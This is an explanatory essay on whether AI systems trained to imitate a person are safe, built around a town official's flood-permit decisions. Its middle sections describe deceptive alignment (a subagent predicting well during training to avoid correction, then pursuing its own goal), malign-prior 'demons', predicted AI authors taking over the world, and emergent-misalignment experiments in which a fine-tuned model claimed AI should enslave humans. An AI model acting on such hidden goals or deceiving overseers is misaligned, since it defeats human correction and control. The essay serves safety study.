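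The engineers could use a wider set of candidates, such as every program that runs quickly enough, with more weight on short ones. But if the shortest program that behaves like the official is a million bits long, her starting weight would be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, α would have to be even smaller, and the bounds grow with roughly the fourth power of 1/*w*. Training on her decisions first would help, since her weight nearly doubles whenever half of the models confidently predict the wrong decision. But four hundred yes-or-no decisions carry at most 400 bits, far too few to single out a program that long. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that realizability is infeasible in many settings. They think an imitator would plausibly still be fairly safe if the best available model rarely caused bad events, but they do not prove it.

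The results about whole runs also assume *fairness*. The world must respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and the demonstrator must not behave differently because the imitator made some earlier choices. Both conditions could easily fail in the town. Farmers might accept a refusal from the official but challenge the same refusal from a machine. The official might read a file more suspiciously if she knew that the imitator had handled its earlier stages.

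However, the theory doesn't require the world to restart between attempts. Most earlier guarantees assume many similar runs, which the town can't have because it has only one valley.

The conservative imitator could also make the KL budget safer. Since it never gives an action a higher probability than the official would, a planner that stays within a budget relative to the imitator also stays within that budget relative to her. Cohen and colleagues prove this too, again assuming realizability. If one kept model assigns zero probability to her approving the gates, no finite budget allows the planner to approve them. The drawback is that the planner may find no permitted action and have to ask for help. As of 2024, nobody had a practical way to approximate the conservative imitator for large models. Several trained models could be used in place of the kept set, but where a catastrophe is possible,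 Cohen and colleagues would not rely on this without a strong argument that those models cover all the relevant possibilities.

### Outcomes without precedent

A usable standard for value queries has to hold for each plan separately, because a search may find any exception. It can be stricter about wrong approvals than about wrong refusals, which lose a scheme but flood nobody. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the official would approve plan *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the imitator approves it without asking her. For every plan that the software could submit, the standard would be

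$$q(x)\le p(x)+\delta$$

After *N* submissions, the imitator will on average have approved at most *N*δ more bad plans than the official would have. For a million submissions and a δ of one in 100 million, that is at most 0.01 extra bad plans. Resubmissions count towards *N*, because if the imitator's answers are random, the software could keep resending a rejected plan until it was approved. If the imitator always gives the same answer to the same question, the standard forbids it to approve any plan that the official would certainly refuse.

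The official's old files can't show that an imitator meets this standard for the gates. The conservative imitator meets it with δ = 0 if the true model is in the kept set. Because it uses the lowest probability from any kept model, it also meets the standard for a particular plan if just one kept model gives that plan a probability no higher than the official's. That model can be wrong about her in other ways, as long as it has predicted her past decisions well enough to stay in the set.

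So for each kind of unprecedented outcome, the engineers need a plausible model that predicts the official would object. They can ask her about hypothetical cases, such as a scheme that floods the next village, and give more weight to the models that predict her objections. This covers only the cases somebody thinks of, and there will always be more simple new events. Alternatively, they could add a model that copies her on familiar cases and rejects everything unfamiliar, with enough weight to stay in the set. The imitator would then never approve an unfamiliar plan by itself. When its other models favoured such a plan, it would nearly always have to ask her, and a planner that kept producing new schemes could soon take up all her time.

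## Whether a system trained to predict people could pursue aims of its own

So far, every wrong approval in the town has been unintentional. The imitator had too little data about the official, or the wrong candidate models, and the planning software found a case it got wrong. A deliberate mistake would be much harder to test for. If training produced a *subagent*, a goal-directed process inside the trained imitator, with a goal that the official doesn't share, it could get all four hundred permits right and deliberately give its one wrong answer on the gates.

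Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments, which come from forum posts, a blog, a short story, a tweet and a long technical paper. They rewrote each argument as a list of steps to show which step fails. Not all of the original writers hold the conclusion firmly. Christiano claims only that his argument may be correct for the AI people end up building, and the writer Gwern Branwen considers his scenario just plausible enough to discuss.

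### The official plans, so her imitator must too

To get the meadow scheme through the council, the official might talk to the farmer first, then the treasurer, and hold back the costings until both had agreed. An imitator that predicts her well has to work out this plan, so it needs some ability to reason from ends to means. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023, anything that can simulate a person reasoning this way contains the ability to do it. The danger is that a process good at finding means may find that control over people is the best means to its end, and take control.

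Cohen and Hutter answer that a system can find a plan without carrying it out. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of what those actions do, and it returns a plan. In their example, the goal is to manufacture computers, and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and use a bank account. The routine stores a list of keystrokes in memory but doesn't send any emails. The routine would be dangerous if its possible actions were changes to that same memory, because returning the plan would then carry it out. But an imitator doesn't need that kind of plan to predict what a person will do.

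One argument is that people plan a bit lazily, so a system trained to predict them has no obvious need for the kind of planning that would use every resource within reach.

This seems right about the routine, but if the town has the imitator act in the official's place, it may send real emails, carrying out the plan. That is fine if the plan is the one she would have made, but David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, worries that it might be a different one.

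### Planning without the person's limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) argues that a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations should learn something close to the process behind a person's decisions, including planning. But it probably won't learn that process exactly. A person may plan only so far ahead, or stop caring about gains beyond some point, and the learner may infer the same planning without the limit.

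A rule with limits takes longer to describe than one without. "Choose the scheme that prevents the most flood damage" is a short rule. The official's real rule might be to prevent most of the damage, over about fifty years, using one of the six or so schemes she thought of that morning. If her limits take 200 bits to write down, and each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, the planner without limits starts with 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of the accurate model.

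Suppose that on files where her limits matter, the accurate model gives her actual decision a probability of 0.9, while the unlimited planner gives it 0.1. Each of these files favours the accurate model by a factor of nine, or about 3.2 bits, so 64 of them would put it ahead. If only ten of the four hundred files are of this kind, the unlimited planner remains the leading explanation.

In a forum exchange with Krueger, Cohen replied that a dangerous planner would be ruled out much faster than this. If a model described the official as someone who would take over the world to reach her goal, her ordinary behaviour would rule it out at once. A model with human-like planning and a slightly wrong goal might last for a while, but Cohen couldn't see how a dangerously powerful planner would. He agreed that a good imitator should contain a planner, because people are planners, but thought it should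 be a weak, conservative and lazy one.

Krueger called this a very good argument but wasn't sure how decisive it was, because Cohen was describing a Bayesian predictor like the one in his household proposal, and Krueger was thinking of a neural network. A neural network might learn through a series of "aha" moments, with something more like memorisation in between. It might learn to plan in general before it learned to plan like a human, "warts and all", and the period between the two would be dangerous.

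Cohen and Hutter later made a fuller case against Krueger's argument. A learner has to fit the whole record, and a model that copies the official on most files but plans optimally on a few special kinds would be oddly cumbersome. People can't generally recognise optimal decisions, so nobody could assemble a record made up only of them. And an advanced learner will probably make any small change to the model that would explain the data better.

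These are good reasons to expect training to end with the right result, but Krueger's window comes before training ends. The window is probably harmless for an imitator trained only on old files, because a half-trained planner's outputs go only to a scoring program. It matters more for a system that keeps learning while it works, as Cohen's household imitator does, and it would matter a great deal if a planner could use that time to protect itself from further training.

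A commenter on Krueger's post suggested training the imitator against a checker that tries to tell it apart from the person. Even a fairly simple checker should detect an imitator that takes over an AI laboratory by force, since the person wouldn't do that. To catch subtler plans, the checker would need access to the imitator's internal states, but the commenter argued that detecting a bad plan should be no harder than inventing it. Krueger was worried about systems people might build in the coming decades, and he thought it unrealistic to expect such an ideal checker by then.

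Krueger also gave some reasons why the problem might be less serious. An imitator's mistakes may be fairly harmless, and engineers could choose models that can't easily represent planning. The person may also rely on information that the imitator lacks, so the imitator's solution may look very different from the person's. He remained significantly uncertain about how much the issue matters.

### Choosing what to think about

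A goal could also come from prediction itself. With limited computing time, the imitator may have to choose between estimating the water level behind an embankment and checking how the official treated the same builder last year. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a process making such choices must have a goal, in this case an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to reach with control over everybody and everything, so the process would try to get that control.

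To pursue aims of its own, the process would have to believe that its choices can affect the world outside the computer. Cohen and Hutter think it would have no reason to. On a simple account of its choices, thinking about water levels changes which calculation runs next, a prediction comes out, and nothing after that matters. A more elaborate account includes the physical computer and everything on Earth that it might affect. Both accounts fit the process's experience equally well, because engineers design computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it finishes. A learner that prefers simple explanations should therefore keep the simple account.

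Hardware can leak, and a calculation might conceivably exploit a leak to affect the outside world. But until this has happened once, the process contains no evidence that such an effect is possible, so nothing would lead it to search for one.

Cohen and Hutter argue that the elaborate account needs an extra rule connecting each possible choice to a change in the computer. One objection is that a good predictor of people already contains a lot of information about Earth, including its computers, so the elaborate account should need almost nothing more. They reply that, to compare its options, the process needs information not only about what the computer actually does but also about what would happen if it took the options it will reject. No description of the actual world contains that information.

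The reply is most convincing if the process aims only to make its current prediction accurate. In the town, the imitator's decisions affect later files, since houses go up behind the embankment it picked and their owners apply for permits. A process that aimed for accuracy over many years could learn from those files that its outputs change the valley. It might then favour outputs that made the official easier to predict.

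Ordinary training doesn't reward looking that far ahead. But in the discussion of his post, Krueger warned against relying too much on this. He thought such systems might still behave as if they were trying to influence the world, depending on their task and on details such as how developers choose among trained models.

### Behaving well until training ends

In the argument from *deceptive alignment*, a subagent has the beliefs that the attention-directing process lacked. The argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. In the version for imitators that Cohen and Hutter reconstruct, the subagent believes that it is part of a program running on Earth. It also believes that its outputs during training affect how the engineers' algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine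 what the network does), and that its outputs after training will affect the world.

The subagent therefore predicts the official well during training to keep its parameters from being changed, and pursues its own goal later. Its record on the four hundred files would be as good as an honest imitator's.

Cohen and Hutter had to adapt the argument because the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, and the paper claims only that deceptive alignment could happen. Hubinger says the point applies to machine learning in general. Cohen and Hutter think an example about one kind of algorithm shows little about another.

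They also doubt that the subagent would have the necessary beliefs. Training favours a subagent only if it helps the network predict the current file, and nothing that happens after the next parameter update affects that prediction. The subagent also can't work out from physics which part of the world counts as itself, and existing planning programs seem to work without settling that question. A large language model could certainly learn from its training text how developers train networks, but predicting text doesn't obviously require it to also treat those facts as reasons to protect some set of parameters.

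### Whether training would wear the subagent away

Even if such a subagent appeared, Cohen and Hutter expect training to degrade it. Part of the network, which they call the subimitator, has to work out what the official would do. During training, the subagent is useful only for passing on the subimitator's answer. They compare it to a queen whose job is never to use her power, which a rock could do just as well. Any of the common ways of favoring simple networks should replace the subagent with a fixed "yes", because its parameters would be more useful for spotting exceptions.

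The subagent can't protect itself by behaving cleverly, because its only acceptable action is to fully endorse the subimitator's answer. Anything else makes the prediction worse, and training then changes the subagent's parameters. But endorsing the answer leaves it no other choices it could use to control how training adjusts a huge number of parameters.

A toy calculation can test this. Let *h* be the probability that the subimitator gives to the official's actual decision, and *d* the probability that the subagent would give it if left to itself. Let *g*, between 0 and 1, be how far the subagent lets the subimitator decide. The prediction error on a file is

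$$L=-\ln\big(gh+(1-g)d\big)$$

For a parameter φ that affects only *g*, the error changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\varphi}=-\frac{h-d}{gh+(1-g)d}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial\varphi}$$

If *h* is 0.97 and *d* is 0.2, training changes φ to raise *g*, so the subagent interferes less over time. But if the subagent already endorses every answer so firmly that small changes in φ leave *g* at 1, the last factor is zero and the prediction error does not change φ. The subagent then survives without needing to control anything, because it has no effect.

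Something else would have to remove the subagent. Weight decay, which many developers use, could do so because it shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If each step removes 0.01 per cent, a parameter that nothing else maintains keeps about 37 per cent of its size after 10,000 steps and about 0.005 per cent after 100,000. So whether the subagent wears away may depend on how engineers train the network and for how long.

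Cohen and Hutter think an update of exactly zero is highly unlikely. Their claim is more plausible if the subagent shares parameters with the rest of the network, because improvements elsewhere would then disturb the subagent. They consider a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If the developers stop training it on music, its ability to identify artists will fade as the parameters adapt to pictures. A subagent inside the subimitator should fade in a similar way.

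They don't call this argument conclusive, since it depends on how future networks are designed. It still makes Krueger's window less worrying, because a planner that appeared early would have to persist through all the training that followed. The 2019 paper leaves open the possibility that one would persist, but doesn't show that this is likely in an imitator.

### Demons among the explanations

Christiano argues that the danger comes from the explanations a very thorough predictor considers. One such predictor is the ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every computable model of the official. Its starting weights favour short programs and are known as the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior.

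Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws. As *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains, such a program must also specify an output channel, a rule for reading data out of the universe. In a universe made of a grid of cells, the channel might record one cell at regular intervals. If the universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve and gradually take control of most of it, perhaps including whatever the channel reads.

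Suppose these beings suspect that someone elsewhere is using programs like theirs to make predictions. If they randomise what they broadcast, some of them might happen to output the official's decisions, file after file. The predictor would then give weight to their universe as an explanation of her decisions. When somebody asks about the gates, those beings would output whichever answer serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be deceiving him about everything he saw.

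This is the same malignancy in the prior that threatens QACI and Christiano's construction. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor used to forecast what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. If demons control the prediction, they control the supposed result of that year's thought.

Such an explanation could compete with the true one because the true one is long too. It has to describe the laws of physics and then specify where in an enormous universe the official's files are. Christiano thought the alternative could be shorter. If the beings choose to broadcast data on which important decisions depend, their choice rules out most of the places in the universe where the data could be, and the program doesn't have to describe that choice separately.

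Cohen and Hutter reply that a program could make the same choice without the beings. They compare three explanations of the files:

| Explanation | What the program has to describe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | How Earth works, and where on Earth the files are |
| Direct selection | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world Earth is, and where the files are |
| Demon | A universe whose beings broadcast data from important and exploitable worlds, which such world Earth is, and where the files are |

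They think that direct selection must be simpler than the demon, because the demon also needs the beings. Direct selection is also harmless, because it contains nobody who would want to lie about the gates.

Christiano disputes this in the comments on Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021), arguing that it is hard to specify "data that someone uses to make an important decision". The demon's program can use a much simpler rule, such as reading off the highest-energy events in the universe, and the beings can then put their message where the program will read it. They could run extreme physics experiments, arrange matter in star-sized clumps, or build a quadrillion cameras. They wouldn't have to be very committed either. If they chose at random to attempt this with a probability of only 1 per cent, the penalty would be about 7 bits.

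Cohen objects that the beings can't observe the output channel, so they would be guessing. In his example, 80 output instructions with three possibilities each make about 10³⁸ combinations, which look equally likely from inside, so intelligence doesn't help the beings guess. Christiano answers that they can ignore most of the rules, which they have no way to control, and work on many of the others at once.

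Elsewhere in the debate, Cohen estimated how many bits each part of the story would cost:

| Part of the explanation | Estimate in bits |
|---|---|
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 |
| The channel has not yet begun to output anything | 18 |
| The beings guess correctly about a channel they can control | 40 |
| They decide to broadcast data that matter to decision-makers | 15 |
| They decide to lie at some point | 5 |
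| Total for the demon | 96 |
| Direct selection | 30 |

A difference of 66 bits makes the demon about 7 × 10¹⁹ times less probable than direct selection. After further discussion, Cohen lowered the 40 to 25, which still leaves a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵. But his ranges could also make the demon more probable, since the low ends of his original ranges for it add up to only 47 bits, while his range for direct selection went up to 100. The 15 and 5 bits together imply that only about one civilisation in a million would try, which Christiano thought surprisingly low.

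Cohen and Hutter further object that if demons were the simplest explanation of the official's files, they would also be the simplest explanation of our own experience, and we ought to believe in them. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* rejects a similar objection that its author used to find convincing. It argues that the ideal predictor differs from us because its prior doesn't favour data from places where someone is making predictions. Under that prior, the data could just as well have come from inside a star. Demons interested in decision-makers would explain why the data came from such a place instead of a star. We don't need demons to explain this, because we already know that anyone making predictions about our universe is part of it.

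The post's guess is still that the prior isn't malign in practice. For it to be malign, the demons' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly quickly and contain a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care very much about influencing other universes.

Real predictors are less exposed because they can't wait for a program to simulate the whole history of a universe. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the ideal predictor isn't computable, so the demons couldn't simulate anyone using it. They could study practical predictors, but those would probably favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of demons is slow. A commenter replied that understanding a system well enough to influence it can take much less than a full simulation. For example, an expert advising a government can learn what makes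 officials trust one adviser over another without simulating the government.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* makes a related argument without the universal prior. In its example, a very capable predictor has to advise humans about a war with aliens. It reasons that it may be in a simulation, run by someone whose values are probably closer to the aliens' than to ours. It may then predict whatever the simulators would reward. The argument depends on the predictor reasoning about its own situation, which predicting the official's permits would never require.

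Demons therefore seem a remote danger for an imitator that a town could actually train. They are a more serious problem for mathematical definitions of a simulated person that place no limit on computing time. The conservative imitator has some protection even in theory. If it kept the true model, a demon among its other models could make it refuse too much or send the official too many questions, but couldn't make it approve the gates on its own if she never would approve them.

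### When the likeliest author is an AI

An imitator can also produce an AI's behaviour simply because it predicts that an AI is writing. In Branwen's 2022 story, *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, a model trained on human text comes to treat its own recent outputs as the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It continues the story as such stories usually go, and so takes over the world.

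Cohen and Hutter reply that a model trained on human writing should normally predict text as if a human wrote it, because humans wrote its training data. Someone could deliberately prompt it with a story about a superintelligence, as people did with a system called ChaosGPT. Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human writer. No human writer knows how to take over the world, so nothing terrible would happen if a novelist typed such a story into a computer connected to the internet.

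The reply depends on a human having written the text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the possibility that a predictor asked to continue a person's text will predict an AI's text instead, because machines may write much of the text in the future. Suppose the town's engineers ask for the official's assessment of the gates, dated several years from now. If the imitator expects an AI to write 30 per cent of such reports, it should give a 30 per cent probability to an AI author. Now suppose they ask for forty flawless pages within the hour, which is nine times as likely to come from an AI. The probability of an AI author rises to

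$$\frac{0.3\times 9}{0.3\times 9+0.7}\approx 0.79$$

The imitator could be dangerous without having aims of its own. If it models the AI author as having bad aims and being good at pursuing them, an accurate prediction will include text that serves those aims. More accurate prediction wouldn't help, and asking for more than the official could do makes the problem worse. The engineers could reduce the risk by training only on documents she wrote herself, after checking that she hadn't pasted in a chatbot's draft, and by asking only for work she could plausibly have done.

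In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) describe language models trained by prediction as simulators that can produce characters with almost any goals. To predict a story well, such a model has to give the hero enemies, even if the hero would prefer none. Bereska and Gavves distinguish these simulated characters from the agents that developers create by training models further with reinforcement learning. An imitator of the official is safe in this respect only if it keeps simulating the official.

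### How narrow training can change the character

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* show that a little further training can change which character a model plays. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

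In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant. Someone who secretly gives people unsafe code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and a model that has learned to predict people may generalise from the first behaviour to the others.

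A follow-up by researchers at OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), supports this explanation. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after the additional training, and found that a pattern associated with a "toxic persona" controlled the effect most strongly. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. They also found emergent misalignment in models without safety training and after reinforcement learning. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

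The best-known results are only indirect evidence about a pure imitator, because they come from chat models that developers had already trained to act as assistants. The results also don't show a subagent with a stable goal, since the altered models still behaved well much of the time. However, the insecure-code training was a form of imitation, in which the model learned to predict an assistant's answers. The town's engineers could run into the same problem if they started with a chat model and trained it further on the official's files. If she had left known risks out of some of her reports, the model might learn to do the same and also become less honest on subjects that her files never mention.

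## Whether a person's answers are a sound guide to that person's values

Suppose the engineers have built an exact imitation of the official. Nobody is searching for plans she would approve by mistake, and nothing inside the imitation has aims of its own. Someone asks it about the meadow and gets the answer she would have given. The town still has to work out how well that answer reflects her values, because she could have misread the question or given an opinion she would drop after an hour's thought.

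### What she says and what is good for her

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and circumstances, can vividly imagine any outcome, and makes no mistakes in working out how to achieve his ends. An exact imitation of Lonnie would order the milk, even though Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

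Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, wants for Lonnie rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. A forum essay co-written by crazy88 gives a simple example. Someone going to the cinema should look up the showing times, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she already knows them.

Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. On Railton's version, a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing". This definition covers only what is good for that person. Railton accepts that some people's psychology might make repulsive things good for them, but he would criticise such things on moral grounds.

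A person's good can also differ from what matters most to her. Suppose the embankment would protect the official's own house, while the meadow would serve the town better but leave her house at some risk. She might knowingly choose the meadow. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) explains why such cases are a problem for theories that equate a person's good with her informed desires. On these theories, if people always do what they most want, anything the official does knowingly and voluntarily is in her own interest, so she could never knowingly sacrifice herself. The town should therefore ask what she would choose for the town rather than what would be good for her.

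### Whether one adviser could know enough

Lonnie-Plus needs only some medical facts. An adviser comparing whole ways of living may need to know much more, and Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this makes the approach unworkable. According to crazy88's essay, his argument relies on the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. To judge the meadow scheme by this standard, the official would have to know what it is like to farm the meadow for forty years and to live in a street that floods. But after forty years of farming, she might not experience the street as a lifelong resident does.

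Sobel considers wiping the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. By then her outlook would differ greatly from the one she had while living any of those lives, so she might misjudge them. The process might also drive her mad, or she might see her ordinary self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead. Sobel, as quoted in Murphy (1999), thinks the limitations that these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

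Sobel also points out that a fully informed person's outlook would keep changing, so there would be many advisers, who might disagree. In their essay, crazy88 and a co-author suggest a parliament, an idea they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers would simulate versions of the person that start from different times and develop along different paths, then let some of them vote and trade. No version would have to live every life, so nobody would need amnesia. They admit that no member could compare their own life with all the others. If most paths led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad.

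Voting also has a well-known difficulty of its own. Suppose three versions of the official rank the flood schemes like this:

| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes harming anyone | Embankment | Meadow | Gates |
| Dislikes expense | Meadow | Gates | Embankment |
| Puts the town's farms first | Gates | Embankment | Meadow |

The embankment beats the meadow by two votes to one, the meadow beats the gates, and the gates beat the embankment. If the parliament votes on two schemes and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Trading could break the deadlock if the versions cared more about some comparisons than others. The engineers would then need to compare how strongly different versions care, which is the same problem as comparing different people's well-being.

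Another reply is to require less of the adviser. In *Against utilitarianism*, Branwen reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it assumes the adviser must never err. Without that premise, an adviser may have incomplete information and sometimes contradict herself. Branwen cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell, who argues that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as a ranking of ice cream flavours can. Anton Tupa, in another thesis, denies that an adviser has to live a life to judge it, since knowing the facts about it might be enough. Some pairs of lives might also have no definite ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

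These replies are good enough for a town that uses the official's answers as evidence, because the town needs her to be right about only three flood schemes and can tolerate some error. The replies help less if her conclusion defines an AI's goal, as in Christiano's 2012 construction and QACI, because the AI then has no other standard by which her conclusion could be mistaken.

A commenter on Branwen's post quotes a related puzzle from the philosopher David Enoch. We want our watches to have good batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, if the official's answer made a scheme good, the town would lose the most natural reason for informing her properly before asking.

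Railton has a partial answer. He compares the adviser to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and assigns a probability of one fifth to a certain rate of decay. The physicist gives that figure because of facts about the uranium, and the figure doesn't make those facts true. Similarly, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and situation, and those facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them. On this view, the adviser's wishes measure what is good for Lonnie, so we have good reason to improve the conditions under which the adviser forms them.

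### Whether she would have reason to listen

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, sets out two objections, one of which concerns authority. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and has little empathy. To understand the discomfort this causes, the imagined self who advises her must feel for the friends. But the woman may then be indifferent to her adviser's sympathetic wishes, just as a person who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to.

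Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. It normally takes one sort of person to appreciate a life of close attention to other people, and another sort to appreciate a life of stubborn insensitivity. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely that she would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is very hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

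Rosati's worry about authority depends on the idea that a person's good must connect with what she can care about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that this idea is appealing because, without such a connection, people could ask why they should care about their own good at all. Sarch (2011) argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for the connection succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps the connection but counts people's ideals among their motives. On this view, a blunt woman who wishes she were kinder would have a reason to listen to a kinder version of herself.

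Norlin suggests keeping the adviser closer to the person. Rosati's objections apply to an adviser who knows everything about the person's options, but they may not apply to one who knows only as much as that person could know. This gives the town a reason to ask an official who has read the reports and slept well rather than one who has reflected for a thousand years. As a check, the engineers could show the real official the reasoning that led her simulated self to a surprising conclusion, and see whether she accepted it. If she couldn't follow the reasoning, or followed it and didn't care, the town would have little reason to treat the conclusion as hers.

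Even a well-informed person sometimes has no stable view to consult. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Similarly, the official might regret choosing the embankment once it blocked the view of the river, and regret choosing the meadow once she saw the ruined farm. An imitator that correctly predicted her later opinion of each choice would advise against both.

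### Answers that depend on the question

Psychologists use the term *preference construction* for the idea that people often work out a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already had. In an experiment published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 was told that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72 per cent chose the first.

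A separate group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the second programme and 22 per cent chose the first, compared with 72 per cent who chose the first in the other group. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have answered differently with the other wording.

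An exact imitator would reproduce this effect. If asked about lives saved, it would say that the official wants the safe option, and if asked about lives lost, it might say that she wants the gamble. Both times, it would correctly predict her answer. Averaging the answers across the two wordings doesn't help much, because it gives the first programme 47 per cent and makes people look almost indifferent, even though most had a clear preference under each wording. The planning software's designers could also get the answer they wanted by choosing the wording, even if the imitator made no errors.

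Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, reach a similar conclusion about how happy people say they are. They argue that people form these reports on the spot from whatever information comes to mind, so the reports depend heavily on context and don't reflect a stable inner state.

The official may still have values even if the wording of a question affects her answers. In the disease experiment, both programmes would save 200 people on average, so a small difference in wording could decide between them. She would probably refuse to drown the next village however anyone phrased the question. Wording matters most in close decisions, such as the one between the embankment and the meadow, which are also where the town most needs her answer.

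Careful reflection might reduce the effect, but Railton warns that reflection tends to change the preferences it is supposed to measure. Giving someone complete information could change them much more. He says we would need a "perturbation theory" to correct for this, but he doesn't supply one.

### Human safety problems

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that many of the safety problems of AI systems have counterparts in people, which he calls *human safety problems*. He expects distribution shift to affect human values much as it affects trained networks, because people also formed their values in a narrow range of situations. Dai thinks people probably judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations and often behave badly outside it. This differs from the usual picture of people as sound judges with a few rare blind spots.

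One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to have feelings. May the player shut it down? Does it help to save the game first, if the player never means to resume it? Does it matter if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Always leaving the game on doesn't avoid the problem, because that could waste resources that would do more good in other ways. Most people have never had to form a view on such questions, so their first reaction is poor evidence of what they value, and an exact imitation of the official would have the same first reaction as the official.

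Dai also worries that well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or offer them pleasures they can't resist, like stronger versions of addictive video games. If people asked it for help with ethics, it might produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. An exact imitation is probably more exposed to persuasion than the official herself, since someone could try a thousand arguments on fresh copies of it and then use the best one on her.

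When the persuasion is deliberate, Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage. Testing whether a target has changed her mind is easy, so training an AI to change minds should be easy too. A defender must first distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Isolating the official from everyone would protect her, but it would also deprive her of the conversations through which people improve their views.

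In the discussion of Dai's posts, one critic said that people can reason explicitly and should often notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, or a person can be confident enough in one to overrule the other. Another participant trusted intuition more, because someone might conclude from a grand theory that they should kill a whole class of people, while feeling intuitively that they shouldn't.

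Another critic asked how someone's values could be wrong if those values are themselves the standard. This is the same problem as Enoch's puzzle about the watch. The best answer I can see is that people reject some of their own judgments by other standards they hold. The official might look back on a permit she granted after a long lunch with the builder and say that it was never what she wanted. She was sincere when she granted it, and an exact imitation of her would have granted it too.

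Dai's own proposal is to base the AI's goal on people in better conditions than real people have, perhaps detailed simulations living in a familiar, supportive place, with company and out of reach of manipulators. Because nobody would have the resources to run the simulations, the AI would normally learn from real people, treating their behaviour as a good guide to what the simulated people would want. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI might be able to stop relying on them.

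### Choosing the conditions

Anyone who asks a simulated person a question about values must choose the conditions in which she answers. More time lets her find mistakes, but if she spends it alone, her sanity or priorities may change in ways that nobody has observed. Other people can correct her errors but can also pressure her. The order in which she learns things may also affect her answers. Railton hopes that someone who learned everything would reach the same wishes by any route, but he calls this "a big 'if'".

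A simulated official might also behave differently if she knows that she is simulated. She could take a flood less seriously because no real houses are at stake, or favour her simulated self over the real official. The engineers could hide the simulation from her, but then all her reflection would rest on a false belief, and she might work out the truth anyway.

Taking a majority vote among many copies reduces random mistakes. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if the question is misleading and each copy has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. In practice, copies that start from the same memories and read the same file will make many of the same errors.

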